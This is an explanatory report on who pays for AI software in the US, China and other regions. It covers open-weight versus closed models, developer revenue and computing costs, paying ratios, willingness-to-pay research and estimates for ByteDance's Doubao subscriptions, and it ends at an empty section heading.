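# Who Pays for AI Software in the US, China and Other Regions, and Whether Free Open-Weight Models Can Last

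## Free models, paying users and the question of who covers the cost

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model and run it on their own machines. The company that built it has usually spent heavily on training, but most such companies charge nothing for the download. In 2026 the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. *China's AI competition strategy*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites a ranking of open-weight models led by seven Chinese models. American companies take most of the money that people and businesses spend on AI, and they generally keep their best models private.

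By September 2026, six leading Chinese AI firms together earned about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earned, according to a report by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a collection of research on the industry. Yet Chinese models lead on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers send requests to many companies' models. Yicai's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the marketplace's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. Tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words, by which the industry measures and bills use. The future of free models depends on who pays for all this computing and how much of the money reaches the companies that train them.

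### What a model developer sells

The company that trains a model, called its developer, has several things to sell. The most familiar is a chatbot subscription, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. Developers also sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. For example, a shop that wants an automatic assistant on its website can connect the site to a model's API. Each customer's question then goes to the model, and the shop pays for the tokens in the question and the answer.

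Some customers want more than access to a model, and developers charge them for custom projects. Zhipu, a Beijing developer that also trades as Z.ai, worked with a city investment group in Hangzhou on models for public transport, flood control and the upkeep of roads and bridges. In projects like this, the developer often installs the model on the customer's own machines, which is known as private deployment. Developers can also sell advertising, as MiniMax, a Chinese developer listed since January 2026, does in its companion app Talkie. Wu and Ho add licence fees and indirect income, such as increased sales of cloud computing.

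AI developers outside China rely on subscriptions and API sales, while in China cloud platforms, project contracts and payment for computing matter more, according to The Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money*. A business that works in the US may therefore have no obvious equivalent in China, even for a model of the same quality.

### Open weights and closed models

A large language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these weights until the model can predict text well, and they hold much of what it has learned. A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer or its partners control. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that people can put questions to GPT or Claude through an app but don't have access to the model itself. The developer of an open-weight model publishes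 the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes open weights as free to download, use and modify. A bank can run an open-weight model in its own data centre, so that no customer records leave the building, and train it further on its own documents. It doesn't need the developer's app or API to do this, and the developer may not even know that the bank is using its model.

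AI models vary in how open they are. Some are used only inside the company that made them, others are available only through an app or an API, and downloadable ones come with licences that range from very loose to fairly strict. Alibaba restricted two of its 2024 Qwen 2.5 models to research, then released Qwen3 in 2025 under a licence that allows broad commercial use. Open weights alone do not make a model open source, although the press often uses the terms interchangeably, and James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Scientific American that people confuse the two. An open-source model should come with enough information and code for outsiders to study how its developer made it, and few developers disclose that much.

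The terms "open-weight" and "closed" describe individual models, and one company can offer both kinds. OpenAI and Google publish open-weight models but reserve their most capable systems for their own services. A chatbot can also be free to use even if its model is closed, so someone can use the free version of ChatGPT for years without ever having a copy of the model.

### Training once, serving every time

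A developer's two main costs are training, which is making the model, and serving (also called inference), which is running the finished model. The developer pays for training once per model, however many people use it, but pays for serving each time the model generates an answer. Research adds to the training cost because developers run many experiments, some of which fail, before the final training run.

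Epoch AI has separated the two for three companies, in millions of dollars:

| Company and period | Revenue | Computing for research and training | Computing for serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,500 | 4,100 | 2,700 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 53 | 142 | 38 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 27 | 183 | 9 |

The Chinese figures come from the two companies' stock market listing documents. Anthropic's are rougher because they come from press reports of its own year-end projections. Even so, the difference in proportion is too large to be an accounting quirk. Anthropic spent about $1.50 on research and training for each dollar it spent on serving, while Z.ai spent $20, probably in part because most of its income then came from private deployments, which run on the customer's machines. The figures are also old for a fast-moving business, and by September 2026 Z.ai was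 earning at a rate of about $1.8 billion a year.

Once a company has written an ordinary program such as a spreadsheet, each additional user costs it almost nothing, because the user's own computer does the work. The company can give the program to millions of people and lose very little on each. Each question to a chatbot, however, uses power and specialised chips that somebody has to buy or rent. In July 2026, the Beijing developer Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

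A file of weights falls between the two. Copying it costs next to nothing, but running the model takes chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. Most people who want to use a model that large therefore go to a host, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access to them, whether or not it made them. Hosts are a small but growing part of the American market. Fortune (2026) reported that 6.1% of businesses that buy AI and use the payments company Ramp paid a host in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January.

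### A free app, free weights and a cheap API

When people say that Chinese companies give their AI away, they may mean any of three arrangements, and a different party pays for each.

With a free app, the developer pays for every answer. About 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users paid in 2025, and answering the rest cost OpenAI $3.9 billion a year, according to the journalist 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a Chinese-language account of Wu and Ho's report. That is less than five dollars a year per free user, but the total rises as more people use the app. Subscribers, advertisers, investors or a profitable parent company have to cover it.

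Free weights move the cost of serving to whoever runs the model, either the user or a host. The developer has already paid for training, and further downloads add nothing to its costs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who studies China's technology policy, told Scientific American that a release "unlocks" computing capacity in which other companies have already invested. That appeals to a company like Moonshot, which has more demand than its chips can serve. But use of the model no longer brings in money by itself. Cloud platforms that host Chinese open-weight models usually owe the original developer no licence fee, the research firm Rhodium Group noted in a September 2026 report covered by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access after a release, but it then competes with every host that offers the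 same model.

A common explanation for China's free models is that they cost far less to train than American ones. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, lists this first among five possible reasons. The bank UBS estimates the training cost at about a tenth of that of leading foreign models. Lower training costs do make the models less expensive to give away, but the comparison with American developers leaves out what the Chinese developers earn. Even a tenth of an American budget can be more than a small company takes in. In the table above, Z.ai's computing bill for research and training was nearly seven times its revenue.

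Unlike users of a free app, API customers pay for every token. Chinese developers charge on average 10 to 20% of what their rivals charge, according to UBS figures in Yicai's *Chinese AI's Cost Advantage Keeps Growing, UBS Securities Says*. If that price doesn't cover the cost of serving customers, the developer makes up the difference, much as it would with a free app. UBS analyst Xiong Wei argues that the low prices reflect lower costs rather than subsidies. The available gross margins, meaning the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, tend to support her view. 张 gives an estimate of 70 to 80% for DeepSeek's V4 models sold through its API, and the figure for Zhipu's API business was 24.6% in the first half of 2026. At those margins, both companies' prices covered the cost of serving customers, but neither figure includes research or training.

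One developer often offers a free chatbot, downloadable weights and a paid API at the same time, so the same model can be free to one person and a source of profit from another. Each time someone uses DeepSeek's chatbot without paying, it costs the company a little money. An engineer who downloads the weights costs it nothing and pays it nothing. When a start-up buys tokens from DeepSeek's own API, the company makes a profit on each answer. Counts of users or downloads don't separate these groups, so a model's popularity reveals little about its developer's income.

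### Paying for the next model

A developer's free releases are sustainable, as the term is used here, if the developer can fund its next model as well as serve its current one. Covering the cost of serving is too weak a test, because a developer can do that and still run out of money for the next model. Published weights stay on other people's machines, and hosts can go on selling access to them even if the developer closes. Users would lose the successor, and an ageing model soon loses its appeal in a field that moves this fast. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability scored where closed models had six or seven months earlier, and a developer that skips a generation falls further behind.

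In the first half of 2026, MiniMax's customers paid more than it cost to serve them, leaving a gross margin of 17.9%. But the company spent two and a half times its revenue on research and development, so investors had to pay for the next model. *Chinese AI Models Are Winning Users With Lower Prices* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that other Chinese developers have also turned to stock markets and new fundraising to pay for computing power. This funding is provisional because investors expect later income to repay them. A parent company's profits from advertising or cloud computing can last longer, provided the parent still sees a benefit.

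Covering the cost also gets harder over time. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, for both training and serving, in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Closed developers face these costs too, and The Decoder estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together use more than $30 billion in cash a year, mostly for training. Anthropic's finances have since looked stronger. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 prospectus showed a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year, along with commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. Chinese developers can train for less, but they compete with models built on budgets of this size.

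Judging whether a developer can keep releasing its models free starts with what people and companies in each country pay, because that limits its direct income. The reasons payment differs between countries show whether that limit is likely to rise. Not every business can survive on a small number of paying users. A free release brings in users and access to others' computing capacity, but it also sends some paying customers to other hosts. Once these effects are known, the developer's income, plus whatever its investors or parent company will add, can be compared with the cost of its next model.

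## How to measure what people will pay in different countries

A developer may earn little in a country because people there see no use for its product, want it but can't afford it, or have found something just as good for free. Sales figures look the same in all three cases, but the developer's prospects differ, so comparing countries requires more than sales figures.

### Value, price and spending

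Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give for a product, which may be more or less than its price. Suppose a designer would pay up to $60 a month to keep ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20. The $40 difference is her consumer surplus, the value she gets beyond what she pays. A student who would pay at most $15 doesn't subscribe, although the tool has some value for him. If a rival then offers an equally good chatbot for free, the designer's spending may fall to zero even though she needs a chatbot as much as before.

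Ability to pay limits willingness to pay. Someone who earns $300 a month is unlikely to spend $60 of it on software, however much it helps. Differences between countries in how many dollars people will pay therefore partly reflect differences in income. Where competition keeps prices down, low spending is also weak evidence that people place a low value on the software.

### Splitting revenue into its parts

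A simple identity links what a company earns from its app to the people who use it:

revenue = users × paying ratio × average price

The paying ratio is the share of users who pay, and the average price is what each payer spends over the period. According to MiniMax's accounts, its consumer apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025. About 1.77 million people paid, or 6.4% of that average, and they spent about $15 each over the nine months. Multiplying users, paying ratio and average price gives about $26.8 million. Advertising added $11.2 million and sales to developers and businesses $15.4 million, for a total of $53.4 million.

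A high paying ratio does not guarantee high revenue, because revenue also depends on how much each payer spends. MiniMax's companion apps, Talkie and its Chinese version Xingye, had a paying ratio of 6.9%, and each payer spent about $5. Its video generator, Hailuo, had a lower ratio of 5.5%, but each payer spent $56. Hailuo earned $17.5 million from its payers, more than twice what the companion apps earned from theirs.

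Most sources cover only part of the identity:

| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Revenue, and sometimes payers and average spending | Usually the split by country |
| App-store estimates | Spending through a particular store | Subscriptions bought on the web, API sales |
| User trackers | Active users | Who pays |
| Subscriber counts | Payers, and the paying ratio if the number of users is known | What they pay |
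| Opinion surveys | The paying ratio as people report it | Actual payments |
| Choice and bidding experiments | Willingness to pay | Actual sales |

App-store estimates can miss much of what users pay. MiniMax paid $2.4 million in commission to outside distribution channels in those nine months. App stores usually charge 15 to 30%, so at most about $16 million of the $26.8 million from its paying users went through them. App-store data would have missed the rest, which was at least two fifths of the total.

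Surveys can err in the other direction, by overstating how many people pay. In one 2026 survey, described below, about a quarter of American AI users said they had access to a paid subscription, roughly five times the share of ChatGPT users worldwide who pay. Employers may have bought some of those subscriptions, and the survey covered every AI tool, not only ChatGPT, in a rich country. People who join online surveys also tend to use more technology than other people.

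Token counts are a poor measure of what people pay. Chinese models lead on OpenRouter, but open-weight models from all countries combined received only 4% of American companies' spending on models, according to 凤凰网's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026).

### Experiments on what a tool is worth

People's answers may not mean much when they are asked what they would pay, so one solution is to have them bid real money. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) gave each participant a fixed sum and let them bid to use an AI tool on a task that earned 50 cents if they succeeded. The researchers then drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. This method, known as Becker–DeGroot–Marschak, encourages honest bids because the bid doesn't set the price. Bidding too high only risks overpaying, and bidding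 too low risks missing a good deal. In this study, however, the bids measured confidence in the tool on a 50-cent task, not the value of a monthly subscription.

Choice experiments, including conjoint analysis, are closer to real shopping. Participants choose between versions of a product that differ in features and price. If they choose a faster model that costs $5 more, the researcher can estimate how much they value speed. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) lists estimating willingness to pay among the method's established uses in marketing.

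The other options available can change people's choices, however. In the first experiment of *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), participants from the US and UK preferred a plan with advertising when it stood between two more extreme offers. Psychologists call this the compromise effect. If researchers offered Americans three plans and Chinese users two, they could find a national difference that was caused by the different sets of plans.

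The most detailed evidence on the value of chatbots comes from studying users' willingness to accept, which is how much money they would want in return for giving chatbots up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,491 American users in July 2025 and, after removing unusable responses, 1,908 in March 2026. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and said whether they would take it in return for going without every AI tool for a month, starting the next morning.

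The researchers then estimated how the chance of accepting rises with the offer:

Pr(accept an offer of p dollars) = Λ(α + β ln p)

Here Λ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the survey answers determine α and β. The median value is the offer that half of users would accept, which equals exp(−α/β). The mean is the area under the curve that shows the share of users who refuse each offer, from $0 to $500.

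In March 2026 the mean was $124.50 a month and the median was about $11. The mean is higher because of a minority of users. About 12% of respondents refused even $500, and the calculation counts each of them at $500, so they contribute about $60 of the mean, or nearly half. A higher cap would raise the mean further.

The researchers multiplied the mean by 115 million American users and by 12 months to get $172 billion of consumer surplus a year. They compared this with about $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for 2025. The surplus had been $116 billion in July 2025, when the mean was $98 and the median was $3.39 (the paper also gives $2.27). *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen's web page tracking later surveys, estimates the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, and the growth came from new users.

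Developers could not collect anything like $172 billion by raising prices. People usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and their income doesn't limit how much they can ask for. The offer also covered all AI tools at once. The average respondent used 2.6 of them, so someone who would want $100 to lose every chatbot might give up any one of them for very little. The median is the better guide to a mass market. A typical American who uses only free tools would want $11 a month to give them all up, well below the $20 price of ChatGPT Plus.

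The answers were also hypothetical, since nobody lost access. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers had checked the method on Facebook by comparing it with experiments in which participants had to give up the site. Without a similar check for AI, the change between surveys is more reliable than either survey's estimate, because any exaggeration probably affects both.

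These surveys covered only the US, so they can't show whether people in China or India value chatbots less. Earlier work on other digital goods suggests that a large difference in spending doesn't necessarily mean an equally large difference in value. Collis compared countries and concluded that digitisation reduces differences in welfare between them.

Researchers can run the same experiment in several countries. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) describes an experiment in which 829 people in the US, Australia, China and Germany chose between AI systems with different traits, in English, Chinese or German. The experiment was about ethics, but adding a monthly price to the traits would let researchers measure willingness to pay in all four countries.

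### Where a company's payers live

张 reports MiniMax's paying ratio of about 6% alongside ChatGPT's 5%, but the comparison doesn't show whether Chinese users pay as readily as ChatGPT's. MiniMax's 6.4% covers customers around the world, and the ratio for China alone could be higher or lower. In those nine months, 73.1% of MiniMax's revenue came from outside mainland China, including 20.4% from the US. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives almost the same share, 73.0%, for the full year. MiniMax also combines Talkie's payers, who are abroad, with those of Xingye, the version for China.

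As of August 2025, only four of the 100 highest-earning AI apps from private companies were Chinese, and Chinese developers' default strategy was to expand overseas, according to research covered in The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025). Adding up these companies' sales would overstate what people in China pay, because the total would include sales to customers abroad.

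### Weekly, monthly and nine-month counts

MiniMax's 6.4% ratio of payers to users also mixes two time periods. The company counts as a payer anyone who made at least one purchase during the nine months, but its 27.6 million users are a monthly average. Someone who bought a few credits in February and never returned still counts as a payer in September. The apps gained 96.9 million new users over the same nine months. Dividing the payers by those new users alone gives 1.8%, and including earlier users would lower the ratio further.

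The 5% of ChatGPT users who pay is a share of weekly users. More people use a chatbot in a month than in a week, so if ChatGPT's monthly total were a fifth higher, the same payers would make up 4.2%. Trackers usually report monthly users for Chinese apps, such as the roughly 380 million for ByteDance's Doubao. Comparing a Chinese app's paying share of monthly users with ChatGPT's share of weekly users makes the Chinese app look worse than it is.

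### Gross and net revenue

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. A month later the figure was $50 billion, although OpenAI had not lost $20 billion in sales. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that the higher figure came from information for investors who wanted to compare the company directly with Anthropic.

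Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through cloud partners differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense (gross counting). On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its $80 share (net counting). Accounting rules allow both, depending largely on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for the service.

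The size of the adjustment varies between companies, so an analyst can't use one company's percentage to convert another's revenue. Net counting would cut Anthropic's revenue by about 6 to 10%, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). Gross counting raised OpenAI's figure by 40%.

However, accounting does not explain the revenue gap between American and Chinese developers. The six leading Chinese firms together earn about $11 billion. That is 10% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic if OpenAI earns $40 billion, as in 张's account, and 8% if it earns $70 billion.

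### Annualised revenue

Annualised revenue is usually the past month's revenue multiplied by 12, which is how Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati define it in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023*. Some companies instead multiply a single week's revenue by 52, so a product launch that brings in an extra $1 million that week adds $52 million to the annual figure, even if sales fall back straight afterwards.

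A fast-growing company's annualised revenue can be far above anything it has yet earned. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement* (2026) reports revenue of $116.6 million for the first half of 2026, or about $19 million a month. By September its annualised revenue was about $800 million, or about $67 million a month. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Four times that is $26.8 billion, but OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $40 billion in July.

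Comparing these rates with a full year's sales can mislead even when the rates are accurate. A target can also be mistaken for a rate. ByteDance's $4 billion is the largest item in the Chinese total, and 张 gives the same number as the company's 2026 target for selling access to models. The other five together earn about $7 billion.

### Purchases that appear in another country

OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially sell ChatGPT or Claude in mainland China. People there can still buy access through resellers with foreign accounts, and the developer then records a customer in the reseller's country. Revenue by country therefore understates what people in China spend on AI, and the developer can't tell from its records by how much.

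Revenue by country depends heavily on how a company assigns its sales, as MiniMax's figures show. MiniMax uses the billing address for its apps and the country of incorporation for business customers. By those rules, in the first nine months of 2025 it earned $13 million in Singapore and $10.9 million in the US, though Singapore has only about six million people. Much of the Singapore revenue probably came from companies registered there that serve customers elsewhere. A Chinese company that bought access through a Singapore subsidiary would count as Singaporean too.

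### Checking a claim that a country "does not pay"

- Establish where the customers live, since a developer's home country may supply only a small part of its revenue.
- Find the number of payers and users over the same period, and use the same period for both countries.
- Look for average spending as well as the paying ratio.
- Check whether revenue is gross or net, and whether it is a full year's sales, an annualised rate or a target.
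- Allow for purchases through resellers, foreign subsidiaries and web pages that app-store data miss.
- Compare prices with local incomes and with the free alternatives people have. If a good chatbot costs nothing, low spending reveals little about what users would pay without it.

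## What consumers pay for AI in the US, China and other regions

In May 2026, as TikTok's owner ByteDance prepared to charge for its chatbot Doubao, the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that American chatbots had about 50 million subscribers among 1 billion monthly users in 2025, a paying ratio of 5%. It expected a ratio of 0.3 to 3% for Chinese services, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance's AI subscription gamble*. The 5% covers American companies' customers worldwide, including those in India and Brazil, and the ratio among people in the US is higher.

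### The American paying ratio

OpenAI's own numbers are close to Morgan Stanley's. About 35 million people, or 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, paid for the Plus plan or the $200-a-month Pro plan in July 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports*. In February 2026 OpenAI announced more than 50 million consumer subscribers, more than 900 million weekly users and over 9 million paying business users, according to Search Engine Land. Consumer subscribers had grown by about 43% in seven months. Most of the increase came from growth in weekly users, because the share who paid rose only from 5% to 5.6%.

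These counts don't separate Americans from everyone else, but app sales allow a rough estimate of the US share. Appfigures' *ChatGPT Crosses $3 Billion in Mobile Revenue, Cementing AI's Paid Future* attributes $1.2 billion of the app's revenue to the US, about 40% of the total. If Americans were also 40% of ChatGPT's 50 million subscribers, 20 million would be paying, or about 17% of the 115 million Americans who use AI tools. The other 30 million subscribers would equal less than 4% of the nearly 800 million weekly users in other countries.

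The estimate could be off in either direction. It assumes that Americans make up the same share of web subscribers as of app store subscribers. Appfigures infers only 10 to 12 million paying mobile subscribers, so most ChatGPT subscribers pay outside the app stores. The 115 million also includes people who never use ChatGPT. Still, 17% is plausible, given that a quarter of American AI users reported access to a paid subscription to any AI tool.

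The share of ChatGPT users who pay may soon rise sharply without bringing in much more money. At the start of 2026, according to The Information, OpenAI forecast that subscribers to its cheaper plan, Go, would increase about 36 times to 112 million during the year. Go costs $8 a month in the US and around $5 in countries such as India. OpenAI expected the more expensive Plus plan to lose 80% of its subscribers, leaving about 9 million, with many people switching to Go.

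These forecasts imply that OpenAI started the year with about 3 million Go subscribers and 45 million Plus subscribers, who paid roughly $0.9 billion a month at list prices. Subscribers in the forecast mix would pay between $0.7 billion and $1.1 billion a month, depending on how many Go subscribers live in countries where the plan is cheaper. Both totals exclude Pro, which has less than 1% of subscribers. OpenAI would have two and a half times as many payers but about the same subscription revenue, and it hoped to earn the difference from advertising. If ChatGPT's paying ratio passes 10%, the price of subscribers' plans will matter more than the ratio.

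### Rich countries outside the US

Appfigures' estimates cover everything that ChatGPT's mobile app had earned by about the end of 2025. Dividing them by each country's population gives a rough comparison:

| Country | App revenue, $ million | Share of about $3 billion | Revenue per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,200 | 40% | $3.50 |
| Japan | 181 | 6% | $1.50 |
| Germany | 170 | 6% | $2.00 |
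| South Korea | 154 | 5% | $3.00 |
| United Kingdom | 152 | 5% | $2.20 |

South Koreans had spent nearly as much per person as Americans, and people in Japan, the second-largest market, had spent less than half as much. Mainland China is missing from the table because OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT there. South Korea may have an unusually large share of people who use ChatGPT or an unusually large share of users who pay, but the table doesn't show which.

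Fortune (2025) reported a Deutsche Bank analysis of transactions processed by financial institutions in the UK, Germany, France, Italy and Spain. The five countries had 15% of ChatGPT's users. Germany and the UK brought in 11% of the app's revenue. France, Italy and Spain rank below the UK in revenue, so each contributed at most 5%, and the five together contributed between 11% and 26%. Users in these countries therefore paid about the world average per user, or somewhat more. If the US has around 13% of users, Americans paid about three times the average.

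According to Deutsche Bank's analysts, more Europeans paid for ChatGPT than for Disney Plus, but the number of European ChatGPT subscriptions had stopped growing during 2025. They wrote that OpenAI "may be struggling to recruit new subscribers". Its worldwide subscriber total kept rising after that, and OpenAI later said January and February 2026 were on course to set records for new subscribers, so either growth in Europe resumed or most of the new subscribers lived elsewhere.

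### India, Latin America and Africa

India had about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, according to *ChatGPT Hits 900 Million Weekly Users as Paid Subscribers Top 50 Million*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle. That would be about 11% of the worldwide total. India isn't among Appfigures' top five countries by spending in the app, so its users had spent at most $152 million there, or 5% of the app's revenue. That is at most about $1.50 per weekly user since the app's launch, compared with roughly $10 for each American who uses AI.

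Some of the difference may arise because most Indian phones run Android, and Appfigures notes that iPhone users subscribe at much higher rates. ChatGPT ranks 21st in all-time revenue on Apple's app store and 52nd on Google's. The figures also leave out web subscriptions, but Indians would have to buy far more of them than other people do to close the gap.

OpenAI launched Go in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, a little under $5. From 4 November 2025, it gave a free year of the plan to people who signed up during a promotion. Google gave many customers of the telecoms company Jio 18 free months of a paid Gemini plan, and the AI search company Perplexity offered a free year to customers of Airtel, Jio's main rival. A subscriber count that includes people on these offers would overstate how many Indians pay.

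OpenAI's first free one-year subscriptions in India ended only in November 2026, and the last of Google's free subscriptions will end in 2027. The share of users who then start paying will be much better evidence of Indian demand than the number who signed up. If 5% of OpenAI's 100 million weekly users in India paid $5 a month all year, the company would earn only $300 million, less than 1% of its annualised revenue of about $50 billion.

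No country in Latin America or Africa is in the top five either, so the same limit of $152 million applies to each. For Brazil, with more than 210 million people, that is about 70 cents per resident at most. The limit for Nigeria is similar, though the true figure is probably far lower. Neither OpenAI's subscriber counts nor Appfigures' top five has separate figures for any country in these regions, so a paying ratio for Brazil or Nigeria based on them would be a guess.

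### Chinese chatbots that charged before Doubao

AFP's *ByteDance rolls out paid subscriptions for China's largest AI chatbot* (2026) described Doubao as the first major Chinese chatbot with a paid subscription. Several chatbots with fewer users had tried subscriptions before. The prices and dates below come mostly from 路's *豆包收费背后* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Doubao's first paying customers.

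| Chatbot and developer | Paid plans began | Monthly price, yuan | What its users paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie Bot, Baidu | November 2023 | 49.9, or 59.9 for a single month | Under $500,000 by May 2024 |
| Qingyan, Zhipu | September 2024 | From 19 | Over 10 million yuan a year, as of December 2024 |
| Kimi, Moonshot AI | September 2025 | 49, 99, 199 or 699 | At most about $90 million a year, as of June 2026 |
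| Doubao, ByteDance | June 2026 | 68, 200 or 500 | No figure by 25 July 2026 |

Baidu, China's largest search company, launched Ernie Bot in March 2023. The paid version offered a stronger model, Ernie 4.0, and better image generation. By May 2024 Ernie was still the only one of China's five most popular chatbots with a paid plan. The research firm Sensor Tower, cited in Fortune (2024), estimated that it had earned less than $500,000 from subscriptions and in-app purchases. At about $7 a month, $500,000 is what roughly 12,000 subscribers would have paid over the plan's first six months. Actual revenue was probably higher, because app-store estimates miss web subscriptions and Google's store doesn't operate in mainland China. But even ten times as much would have been only $5 million. Baidu dropped the paid plan in April 2025 and made Ernie free.

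Zhipu's 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, would come from around 44,000 people if all of them chose the cheapest plan, and from fewer if some paid more. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, earned much more, passing $300 million in annualised revenue by mid-June 2026. More than 70% of that came from API customers, leaving roughly $90 million for consumer subscriptions and business services combined. Some Kimi subscribers live outside China, so this revenue doesn't show how readily Chinese consumers pay. Moonshot also paused new subscriptions in July, which limited its consumer revenue regardless of demand.

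### Doubao's plans

Prices for Doubao's paid plans appeared on its page in Apple's app store in May 2026, and the plans went on sale on 24 June. The standard plan costs 68 yuan a month (about $10), the enhanced plan 200 yuan ($29) and the top plan 500 yuan ($73). Customers who pay yearly get about two months free. University students can buy the standard plan for 38 yuan a month for up to six months, according to 凤凰网财经's *一年6000块的豆包，凭什么让用户掏钱？* (2026).

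Subscribers get a stronger model, Doubao 2.1 Pro, and higher limits on the features that need the most computing. The standard plan allows at least five times as much use of office tasks and expert mode as the free version. The enhanced plan allows four times as much as the standard plan, and the top plan ten times. ByteDance promised to keep the existing free features, so most users don't need to pay.

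Online critics complained that Doubao cost more than ChatGPT. Its cheapest plan, at 68 yuan a month, costs less than ChatGPT Plus ($20) but more than ChatGPT Go in the US, and about twice as much as Go in India. 虎嗅网's *字节开始跟你算账了* (2026) reports that Chinese users are willing to pay 48.3 yuan a month on average, though the article's summary gives no source for this figure. Even if it is right, an average doesn't show how many people would pay 68 yuan, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can earn a lot from the few who value it most.

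The South China Morning Post asked 12 AI users in mainland China about Doubao's paid plans, and 10 were reluctant to pay. One of them, a fund employee in Shenzhen, said she would pay for AI tools but would probably choose ChatGPT over Doubao for work. Twelve people are too few to estimate what share of users would pay. The newspaper also has a possible conflict of interest, because its owner, Alibaba, makes the rival chatbot Qwen. Still, the interviews show that some people who refuse to pay for Doubao would pay for a product they thought was better.

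路 interviewed people who had already subscribed. An online seller on the 200-yuan plan used Doubao to help write product reviews and estimated that it earned her at least 2,000 yuan extra a month. A private-school chemistry teacher on the 68-yuan plan valued the virtual experiments it designed for his lessons but said even this price was a strain on his salary. A blogger complained that her usage allowance ran out after a few spreadsheets and took hours to refill.

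### Rebuilding the estimate of Doubao's revenue

Morgan Stanley estimated that Doubao's subscriptions could bring in between $101 million and $1.5 billion a year. The range is wide because nobody outside ByteDance knew how many users would pay. Working backward from these figures with the revenue formula used for MiniMax's apps gives the bank's assumptions.

The bank's low figure of $101 million is close to what Doubao would earn if every payer chose the cheapest annual plan, which costs 688 yuan, or about $101. At the low end, 0.3% of Doubao's 345 million monthly users pay, which is about 1.04 million people, or $98 per payer.

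For the high end, 3% of 345 million is about 10.4 million payers, and $1.5 billion would mean about $145 from each, more than twelve monthly payments for the standard plan. To reach that average, about one payer in five would have to buy the 200-yuan plan for a year if everyone else bought the cheapest annual plan.

However, 路 reports an assumption that the South China Morning Post left out. Morgan Stanley let the number of monthly users vary from 345 million to 525 million. At 525 million users, a 3% paying ratio gives about 15.8 million payers, and $1.5 billion works out to $95 from each, again roughly the price of the cheapest annual plan. The bank seems to have kept the price nearly constant and changed only the number of users and the paying ratio. If so, the $1.5 billion includes growth of about half in Doubao's users, and with 345 million users the same ratio and price give about $1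 billion.

| Case | Users, million | Paying ratio | Yearly spending per payer | Yearly revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, July 2025 | 700 a week | 5% | $240 | $12.00 |
| Doubao, low end | 345 a month | 0.3% | $98 | $0.29 |
| Doubao, high end with more users | 525 a month | 3% | $95 | $2.86 |

ChatGPT's row assumes that all 35 million payers bought Plus at its list price for a full year, which leaves out the higher price of Pro and any cancellations. Dividing by monthly instead of weekly users would lower its revenue per user to perhaps $10. Doubao would earn less than a third of that per user, even in its best case. Most of the difference comes from price, since each ChatGPT payer spends about 2.5 times as much as a Doubao payer would, while the share of users who pay is at most 1.7 times as high for ChatGPT.

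A ratio of 3%, the high end, would still be a good result for a Chinese chatbot, not far below the rough estimate of just under 4% for ChatGPT's users outside the US. The low end, 0.3%, is less than a tenth of that estimate and would put Doubao's subscription income close to Kimi's, despite Doubao's much larger audience.

### What the plans have earned since

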